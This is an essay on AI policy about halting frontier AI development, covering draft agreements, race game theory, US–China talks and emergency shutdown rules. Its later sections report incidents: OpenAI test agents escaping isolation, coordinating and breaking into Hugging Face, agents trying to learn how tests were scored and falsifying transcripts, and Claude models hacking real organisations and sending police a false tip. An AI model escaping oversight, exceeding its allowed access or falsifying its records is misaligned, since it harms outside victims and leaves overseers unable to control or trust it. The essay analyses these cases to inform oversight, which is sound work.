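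Peter Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a catastrophic successor, even if it could not cause a catastrophe itself. The best models of late 2026 may already fit this definition, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research. When Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement in 2025, they thought letting people run existing models was fairly safe, because those models did not seem able to advance AI research much. A halt that began now would probably also have to control how companies use the models they have, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

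Nobody knows exactly when any of these changes becomes irreversible. Barnett therefore recommends some fairly cheap steps that would keep a halt possible without starting one. Governments could find out where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also keep chip-making equipment limited to a few owners and require developers to report what their models can do. These steps make sense even for a government that doubts it will ever want a halt.

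### Whether a halt would concentrate power or never end

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a pause could turn into an indefinite ban, and that enforcing such a ban would require a worldwide authority with dangerous powers of surveillance and coercion.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course concentrates power far more than the agreement would. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Under the agreement, inspectors would mainly watch data centres and several thousand specialists, and the United States and China would each limit what the other could do.

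This answer works as long as dangerous training needs a large data centre. If algorithms improved until a home computer was enough, a halt would require the kind of surveillance that Matthew Barnett fears. His argument is therefore another reason for supporters of a halt to start early and restrict research, so that they never have to choose between monitoring everyone's computers and giving up the halt.

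The worry about permanence is harder to answer, because the draft requires the executive council to agree unanimously before changing the rules. If every other country thought superintelligence had become safe, the United States or China could still keep the ban in place, perhaps because it feared that the other would build one first. An expiry date would fix this, but it would also let either country end the halt by refusing to renew it. Governments have to weigh the risk of a halt that lasts too long against the risk of one that ends too soon. The first would sacrifice lives and wealth, but people could still lift the halt later, whereas they could not undo an extinction.

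Some halts end as planned. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February, agreed on safety rules and allowed most of the work to resume. But these biologists were a small community without billions of dollars at stake, and most of them thought the risks were manageable.

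### What happens when a halt ends

If chips and algorithms improve during a halt, developers could make a sudden jump when it ends. After five years at Anthropic's normal rate, with threefold annual gains in both computing power and algorithms, the first new training run could be equivalent to one using about 59,000 (9⁵) times as much computation as the last run before the halt.

The developer might have got that far without a halt. But it would have built many models in between, and people could have learned from their failures while the models were still fairly weak.

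This objection applies mainly to halts that stop only large training runs. If governments also stopped research into better algorithms, the jump after five years would shrink to 3⁵, or 243 times. MIRI's draft would reduce it further by letting the executive council cap AI chip production, so that countries could replace old chips and expand modestly but not stockpile them. Governments could also lift the halt in stages, perhaps raising the limit tenfold each year and testing the new models before raising it again. They would need to agree on those stages beforehand, because companies that had waited for years would press hard to go faster.

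### The benefits people would give up

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake". He wrote in ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs, advance research and lower costs for families.

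Supporters of a halt answer that people could keep many of AI's benefits. MIRI's draft permits existing models and encourages research on AI for particular purposes such as drug discovery. But developers increasingly get useful abilities from general models, which may do a specialist's job better than a system built only for that job. Supporters should admit that a halt of several decades would almost certainly lead to deaths that a safe superintelligence would have prevented. Their better argument is that a safe superintelligence is not yet an option, so a halt would delay benefits that nobody currently knows how to get safely.

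The downsides of a halt also depend on how it treats existing models. The Sanders bill forbids even possessing a system with a precursor trait, so it could take away tools that people already use. MIRI's draft would disrupt ordinary users less, although it provides for inspections and military force.

### Cheating and secret state projects

A developer that ignored a halt while everyone else obeyed could gain an enormous lead. According to Scher and colleagues, a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

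At the assumed chip speeds, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days. It would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, the scale at which American state laws start to treat a model as frontier AI, while a cluster of 10,000 would need about four months. Someone cheating with a small cluster could therefore break the agreement quickly, but catching up with the frontier would take long enough for a spy or a whistleblower to notice. Better algorithms would shorten that time, which is another reason the draft needs its limits on research.

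A secret government project is the hardest kind of cheating to rule out. Armed forces may keep AI chips at sites closed to foreign inspectors, and a state that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips before it begins. Peter Barnett observes that even a state with no secret project would have the problem of proving this to its rivals. At sensitive sites, the draft offers less intrusive inspections that rely more on automated monitoring and give foreigners less access. Governments could accept these inspections more easily, but they could also cheat more easily.

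No agreement could make cheating impossible, but supporters of a halt only need to show that a halt with some cheating would be safer than an open race. That is plausible, because a secret project would have fewer chips and researchers, and it could not openly buy more chips. But the project might be less careful than today's companies, with no outside evaluators or free press to report its accidents.

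### What each halt assumes about control

The theorem that no general method can prove every AI system safe does not justify any of these halts, because people allow aircraft and medicines that nobody has mathematically proved safe.

Justifying a permanent ban requires either the much stronger claim that nobody could ever control a superintelligence or a moral argument that people should never build one even if they could control it. Yampolskiy's arguments make control look very difficult over the long run, but they do not show that it is impossible. Congress can repeal any law, so the "permanent" ban in the Sanders bill would last only until enough legislators changed their minds, and the bill includes no test for deciding when they should.

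The case for a halt until researchers know how to control a superintelligence depends only on the claim that present methods cannot control one, which is the claim with the best evidence. People who disagree about other questions, such as whether control is possible at all, can also support this kind of halt. Governments can lift it if control proves possible, and an honest and demanding test will keep it in place otherwise.

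A fixed pause requires more optimism, because it assumes that researchers can learn enough before it ends. Six months could be enough to write safety rules or negotiate a longer halt, but hardly anyone thinks it is enough to solve alignment. Waiting for a trigger also requires optimism, because it assumes that people can control today's models and will notice in time when they no longer can. That assumption is risky because some models already identify possible tests.

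A company can justify stopping alone with the same claim about present methods, because its duty not to impose an intolerable risk does not depend on what its rivals do. A country that wants its halt to protect its own people must also believe either that foreign developers are too far behind to build a superintelligence before the halt has achieved its purpose, or that their governments will stop them too.

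## When rival states have reason to stop together

Many people think that no government will ever agree to a halt, because racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does. On this view, the United States can win by carrying on if China stops, and would lose by stopping if China carries on. Chinese leaders can reason the same way, so both countries race even if both would have preferred that neither did. After the Statement on Superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel et al.).

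Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a shorter sentence for informing on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes a military version in which two rival states negotiate a limit on autonomous strike drones. Each state would do best by building the drones while the other held back.

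A trust game looks similar to a prisoner's dilemma, but a promise is enough to secure cooperation if both sides believe it. Suppose two hunters can catch a deer if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each would rather stay if the other stays, but neither wants to be the only one left waiting. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking its promise even if it is sure the other will not. Which game the United States and China are playing depends on how much they want to win and how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

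### How rivalry erodes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of an AI race. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much each team minds losing, from 0, where the team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

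Each team cuts its safety until a further cut would add more danger than it is worth in extra chances of winning. If the largest possible gap in capability counts for as much as abandoning safety altogether, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
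| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The pattern in these results is more informative than the percentages, which are not forecasts. The race is safer when the teams are less hostile to each other and, in this case, when there are fewer of them. More surprisingly, it is safest when nobody knows who is ahead. When everyone knows, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it takes few if a hostile rival is close behind.

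Under any agreement between governments, inspectors have to tell each side whether the other has stopped, but they don't have to reveal how close the other side was to winning. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make trust harder to build, so governments would have to choose carefully what to share.

In this model, no team can decline to race, and for the most hostile teams a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. But for almost any government, extinction would be far worse than a rival's victory.

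### When stopping becomes the better choice

Roussel and colleagues removed both restrictions in May 2026. In their model two states each choose to race or to pause, and the result depends on four things: how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build one. If a state that paused wins, there is no catastrophe. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. There are four possible results:

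| Their name for it | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it doesn't |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it |

A simplified example, with illustrative figures that are not from the paper, shows where the boundaries come from. Suppose the two states are equally capable, and a safe win is worth 1 to each, a loss 0 and a catastrophe minus C. If both states do the same thing, each wins half the time. A state that races alone wins nine times in ten.

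If the rival stops:

- Stopping is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- Racing is worth 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.765 − 0.135C.
- Stopping is better once C exceeds 0.265 ÷ 0.135, or about 2.

If the rival races:

- Stopping is worth 0.1 − (0.9 × 0.15C) = 0.1 − 0.135C.
- Racing is worth (0.5 × 0.85) − 0.15C = 0.425 − 0.15C.
- Stopping is better once C exceeds 0.325 ÷ 0.015, or about 22.

The second threshold is much higher because a state that stops alone gives up most of its chance of winning but reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%.

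| C | Both stop | Race alone | Stop alone | Both race | Which game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 0.5 | −0.59 | −1.25 | −1.08 | Trust game |
| 30 | 0.5 | −3.29 | −3.95 | −4.08 | Stopping is always better |

C is easier to judge as a gamble. Suppose a government is certain to lose unless it takes a gamble that ends in either a safe win or catastrophe. It should accept a chance of catastrophe of up to 1 ÷ (1 + C), which is one in three if C is 2 and about 4% if C is 22. So a government that would refuse a one in three chance of catastrophe, even to avoid certain loss, is not in a prisoner's dilemma. It would rather stop than race, provided that its rival stops too. I doubt that many governments would knowingly accept worse odds than that, and one that did would be imposing an extraordinary risk on its own people.

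Between the two thresholds, whether a government should stop depends on how much it trusts its rival to stop too, and the trust needed falls quickly as C rises. If C is 3, a government should stop only if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to stop. If C is 10, 14% is enough, because stopping while the rival cheats makes a bad situation only slightly worse, whereas racing against a rival that would have stopped gives up a safe outcome.

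With the settings Roussel and colleagues use for two well-informed enemies, a lone racer wins about 82% of the time. With those settings, their formulas put the thresholds for equal states at about 1.6 and 8.9, so trust matters over a narrower range than in the illustration, but the range starts in nearly the same place.

### How far to rely on the model

The 15% is a guess that Roussel and colleagues chose because median forecasts of extinction are around 5%, while surveys that also ask about other terrible outcomes give higher figures, including 31% in one older survey. If the risk from racing were 5%, the thresholds in the illustration would rise to about 8 and 75. A government that thinks the danger is small can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma with one that thinks it is large, and neither can see the other's estimate.

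There might also be no dilemma, because both states might do better by racing than by holding back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who are always unsafe earn 68 points each if disaster doesn't strike, and two who are always safe earn 59. Racing together is then worse than holding back together only if the total risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Roussel and colleagues leave out this benefit of speed, since in their model somebody gets the prize whether or not the states hurry.

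They also assume that a state that pauses can later build superintelligence without risk. If nobody can learn to control a superintelligence, neither state can win, and a joint stop has to last. Governments might find that easier to accept because neither would lose to the other, or harder because they would have to give up on ever having a superintelligence they could control.

The model has only two players, who choose once. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would shrink the range in which stopping makes sense. Real governments would choose repeatedly, which could help, because each could stop for a month, check on the other, and then stop for another month. This works only while neither is close enough to win within a month.

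States are also made up of people with different priorities. A president may care more about the next election than about a risk ten years away, and officials disagree with each other. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent had publicly described differences between his Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions before playing them down in November.

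Finally, Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. Part of their evidence is President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results. But Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in 2025, so official concern can fall as well as rise. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. That is a reason for more caution about their claim that a moratorium is getting closer than about their algebra, which readers can check.

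The model does refute the claim that racing must be each state's best choice whatever the other does. Racing is always best only if governments fear catastrophe too little compared with defeat, and what they fear can change.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI risk, but not about stopping. A first attempt in Geneva in 2024 stalled, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to try again when Trump visited China in May 2026 (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, Xinhua, 2026). In September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, but their discussion did not cover chip export controls (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce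 ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

After Xi's visit to Washington later in September, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that this is Trump's preferred name for AI. The name doesn't mean the two sides are negotiating over superintelligence in the usual sense.

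A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a war. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack, and Washington could use the hotline to explain quickly what had happened. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what should follow an alert. They had also not announced a separate date for the November dialogue, and there appears to be no public account of it taking place.

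Trump's statements about joint action have changed from month to month. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules for AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). His two November statements are compatible if he would accept a deal with China but not rules that other countries help to write.

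The only specific guardrail so far concerns war. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That is worth having, but it limits only how armies use AI, not what companies build.

China's intentions are also hard to read. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that the essay may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. Chinese companies are meanwhile pursuing recursive self-improvement, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The essay is reasonable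 evidence that the Party tolerates open discussion of the danger, but it does little to show that the Party would give up a chance to win the AI race.

### Chips and the price of a deal

On the day *Qiushi* published its essay, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving companies in China must now identify their users, because Chinese developers had been renting American chips they could not buy. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy, and that few Chinese orders had come in.

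Export controls help the United States slow down by itself because they protect its lead, and the size of that lead limits how long it can wait. But they may make a joint stop harder to agree on. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that the United States had a four in five chance of winning if both countries did the same thing, and that racing alone still improved either side's odds ninefold. The United States would then prefer a joint stop once C exceeded about 0.2, while China would not until C exceeded about 3.7. China's threshold is higher because a country that expects to lose a careful race has more reason to risk a reckless one.

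The United States could make up for this by offering China something in return for stopping, such as access to chips for permitted uses or a guaranteed share of the benefits if someone eventually builds a safe superintelligence. Leaving export controls out of the talks makes the talks easier to hold, but it removes one of the most valuable things the United States could offer.

MacCarthy and Schonander want modest talks in which technical experts exchange good practice on shared problems, such as cyberattacks and unreliable models, without negotiating an arms-control deal. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI development before it negotiates, partly to show China that it is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

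The modest approach is much more likely to produce results in the next few months. Technical exchanges might also persuade each side that the other takes the danger seriously, which is the main thing a trust game requires. But exchanges about testing give neither side a reason to believe that the other would stop. A pause does, because a country can't fake one without losing ground. China could use the time to catch up, though, so the United States would need to decide beforehand how long to wait for a response.

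Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their personal relations are warm, and Trump told Xi that while the two of them are in charge "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But an agreement that has to last for decades can't depend on their relationship, because Trump's term ends in January 2029.

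### Threats of sabotage

Deterrence might work even between states that don't trust each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that each country should expect its rivals to disable any AI project that brought it close to dominance. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) presents American cyberattacks on data centres as the "stick" behind a deal with China.

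Deterrence is attractive because it can work even if the rival isn't certain to disable the project. When C is 1 in the illustration, racing alone is worth 0.63 and stopping is worth 0.5. If the rival has a 21% chance of disabling the project in time, and a disabled project is worth nothing, racing alone is worth slightly less than stopping. Deterrence could therefore restrain a government that doesn't fear losing control and so wouldn't be moved by an appeal to its own safety.

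RealClearWire's article claims that the United States could act alone to prevent China or anyone else from building superintelligence, since large data centres use too much power to hide. This leaves out retaliation, because American data centres are just as visible and China could attack them in return. A government that expects retaliation may not carry out its threat to attack, and a rival that suspects this may ignore the threat.

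Nuclear deterrence also had a fairly clear threshold, because everyone can tell whether a bomb has gone off. Nobody has agreed how close to superintelligence is too close, and a rival would have to judge a developer's progress from outside, perhaps from stolen documents. It could act too early and attack an ordinary commercial project, or act too late, when the developer might already have copied the weights elsewhere.

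*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war. Standing threats of sabotage would probably increase that danger, because in a crisis each side would have a reason to blame the other for any failure at its own data centres. Governments that rely on such threats would need a working hotline even more than governments that had agreed to stop.

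## Decisions in an emergency

Suppose that, before any government has halted development, a frontier developer finds ambiguous signs that a model already running internally is working against the company. If the model is dangerous, it may escape the company's control within hours or days. Shutting it down would interrupt valuable research and perhaps cut off customers. The people who understand the system best also built it, own shares in the company and may have approved the test that went wrong.

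Whoever decides whether to stop an AI system can err by stopping a harmless one or by leaving a dangerous one running.

### When to stop

Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the system keeps running, H the harm a catastrophe would do, and C the cost of stopping. Carrying on has an expected harm of p × H. If stopping reliably prevents the catastrophe, it is the better choice when p × H is greater than C, or

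p > C ÷ H.

If a shutdown costs $10 billion and would prevent $10 trillion in harm, it is worth the cost when the probability of that harm is above 0.1%. If the shutdown had only a 50% chance of working, the threshold would double to 0.2%.

Leaders who follow this rule will raise many false alarms. If they always stopped at exactly 0.1%, about 999 of every 1,000 stops would prove unnecessary. The stops would still be worth making, because all 1,000 would cost $10 trillion, the same as the one catastrophe they prevented.

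A short stop needs much less justification. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If shutting everything down for a day costs roughly that much, a one-day stop is worthwhile at a risk of about 1 in 55,000.

Leaders often want more evidence before they act, and shutting a model down briefly lets them gather it safely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, and a day's investigation would show whether it is. If the model is dangerous and stays on, it has a 10% chance of escaping human control that day and causing a catastrophe.

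| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stop for good at once | $10 billion |
| Investigate while the model runs, and stop it if it is dangerous | About $10.1 billion |
| Pause the model for a day to investigate, and stop it if it is dangerous | About $0.3 billion |

The rule is less useful for the very worst outcomes. If each life is worth $1 million, extinction would do $8.2 quadrillion of harm, and a risk of about 1 in 820,000 would justify a shutdown costing $10 billion. Nobody can tell such a small risk from zero during a crisis, and anyone could demand a shutdown by imagining a large enough disaster. Leaders therefore need to choose observable warning signs in advance instead of estimating p during the crisis.

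### Why people wait anyway

The company pays most of the cost of stopping but would bear only a small part of the harm. Anthropic could lose at most its own value, which was $965 billion in May, so its financial threshold for a $10 billion stop is about 1%, ten times the public's.

Executives also know that everyone will see the losses from a shutdown but not any catastrophe it prevented. After a few false alarms, they may find it hard to defend another shutdown, even if the earlier ones were all justified.

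Staff get used to warnings, too. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times and had made only 27 of those incidents public. Staff who have seen dozens of such incidents end harmlessly may expect the next one to end the same way.

People can also put the burden of proof on the wrong side, by requiring proof that an action is dangerous rather than proof that it is safe. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's final launch, in 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which didn't prove that the launch would fail, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The launch went ahead though nobody had shown that it was safe, and all seven astronauts died.

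### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is the best-documented case of people having to decide whether to stop AI agents that were already out of control. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
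| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal OpenAI service | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's own monitoring flagged an intruder | Hugging Face shut the intruder out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew the intruder was a group of AI agents, but not whose | It told the public and said it had reported the attack to the police |
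| 17 July | OpenAI had heard about the attack | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alarm led OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems | It stopped the hacking tests soon afterwards |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies made the connection |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |
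| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| 29 July | OpenAI found another version from the same family still running | It shut that version down |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to monitoring software that uses AI to pick out real threats from routine activity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the attack* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. No one at OpenAI knew about the attack, so no one there decided to end it.

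OpenAI's leaders knew less about the attack than their staff did. By 27 June, responders had found agents passing messages to one another and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network. More than a week later, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Top executives received regular reports once staff had worked out the scale of the attack, around 20 July.

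California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI learned of its role in the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face to get the stolen credentials cancelled, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives OpenAI's version, but took it from a talk by OpenAI. In both accounts, OpenAI discovered its role about a week after the attack ended.

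The advice on 27 June looks like a mistake even without hindsight. OpenAI could have stopped the test and run it again later. If stopping had cost $100,000 and a break-in could do $100 million of harm, stopping would have been right at any risk above 0.1%. These figures are invented, but agents that were already coordinating and moving through the network surely posed a larger risk than that. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

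Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI could have fixed the wrong problem and restarted it. OpenAI did much the same in July, when responders repaired the service they had found compromised and tests resumed within two days. The day after that, agents reached the internet by another route. Before restarting, OpenAI needed to understand why the agents were trying to get out, as well as fix the route they had used.

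### What METR concluded

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their three investigators spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though they recognised that it went beyond their assigned tasks. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

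METR also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. In an emergency, leaders may have little besides such records to rely on. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

METR did not investigate OpenAI's response, so the account of who knew what and when comes largely from OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise.

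METR acknowledged that a full investigation of an incident like the Hugging Face attack could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Leaders therefore can't wait to learn why the agents misbehaved before deciding whether to stop. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

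OpenAI has since adopted a better rule. If its monitors raise a severe alarm and the staff on call can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But 700 agents can do a lot in half an hour, so OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

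### Incidents that nobody noticed

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but that a misconfiguration had left them connected.

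Anthropic acted quickly once it found the first signs. It stopped all its hacking tests that day, notified the three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. But about three months had passed since the earliest incidents, and the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have taken much longer to look.

The review covered hacking tests, but Claude also caused trouble in other kinds of test. On 18 July a Claude model practising tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first heard about this from Anthropic in October. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it misled no detectives. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide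 Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

A stopping rule doesn't help people who don't know they have a decision to make. Both companies took far longer to detect trouble than to act on it, so faster monitoring would probably have prevented more harm than braver executives would have.

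### When companies must tell the authorities

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the danger | 24 hours |
| New York, from January 2027 | The developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
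| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death |

The New York deadline comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The European code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

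California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The attack killed or injured no one, caused no catastrophe, and happened during a kind of safety test that the law exempts. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the law also covers a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. It is debatable whether the exemption applies here, because it is for tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The state would still have to show that the evasion materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

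A stricter deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI told the public a day after it discovered its role. All these deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a company with poor monitoring can meet them and still report an incident months after it happened. Legislators could address this by requiring continuous monitoring of risky tests and counting the deadline from when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident.

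Reports under California's law go to the state's emergency office, not to the public or the organisation under attack. That organisation needs the warning most urgently and should not have to wait for officials to pass it on.

### Who may order a shutdown

A company's chief executive or board can stop any project, but neither is likely to be watching the monitors in the middle of the night. OpenAI says it still has to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify the victims and approve a restart. Nuclear power stations are a good model. Operators can shut down a reactor without asking the owner, and it also shuts down automatically if certain readings pass a limit. Restarting the reactor requires more checks than shutting it down.

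AI companies could let anyone on duty stop a test and require approval from someone outside the project to restart it. Staff should not lose pay or promotion over a false alarm made in good faith, because the next person would then wait to stop a test.

Officials have much less power to act quickly. No American statute clearly lets them order a developer to switch off a running model. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so, but only after someone outside the company learns of the danger and brings a case. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended, and California sued in November.

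The president could try to use emergency powers. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, and a later law lets a president impose economic restrictions in response to foreign threats. Congress didn't write either law for an AI system escaping from an American company, and lawyers could spend days arguing over whether they apply. A narrow law would be better. It could let a named official order a 72-hour stop after stating the evidence for it, and require a judge to review any extension.

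### When switching it off no longer works

A shutdown order works only on copies that somebody can find and reach. While a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can stop it. If a thief copies the weights, or the model copies them to a rented server, the developer can switch off its own copy, but that doesn't affect the other. If the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have them, and some may be in countries that ignore the order.

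A connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy a terabyte, roughly the size of the largest open models, in about 13 minutes, less than half the time OpenAI gives its staff to rule out a false alarm. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take about nine days. Limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights is therefore one of the easiest ways to gain time, and Anthropic began introducing such limits in 2025.

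Once a dangerous model is out of its developer's control, governments would have to control the computers that could run it. Barnett describes doing this either by looking for forbidden uses of chips or by checking that chips run only approved models. Nobody has built a system that could do either on every small cluster.

The rule for when to stop an AI model should take into account whether its weights have got out. Stopping it before then might mean losing a few days' work, while stopping it afterwards could mean seizing computers around the world, with no assurance of getting every copy. Publishing a frontier model's weights therefore needs stronger evidence of safety than almost any other decision, because no later decision can reverse it.

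### Rehearsing the decision

The best-known account of such a choice is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, researchers at a fictional American company find worrying but inconclusive evidence that their best model is deceiving them. A Chinese rival is about two months behind. In October 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

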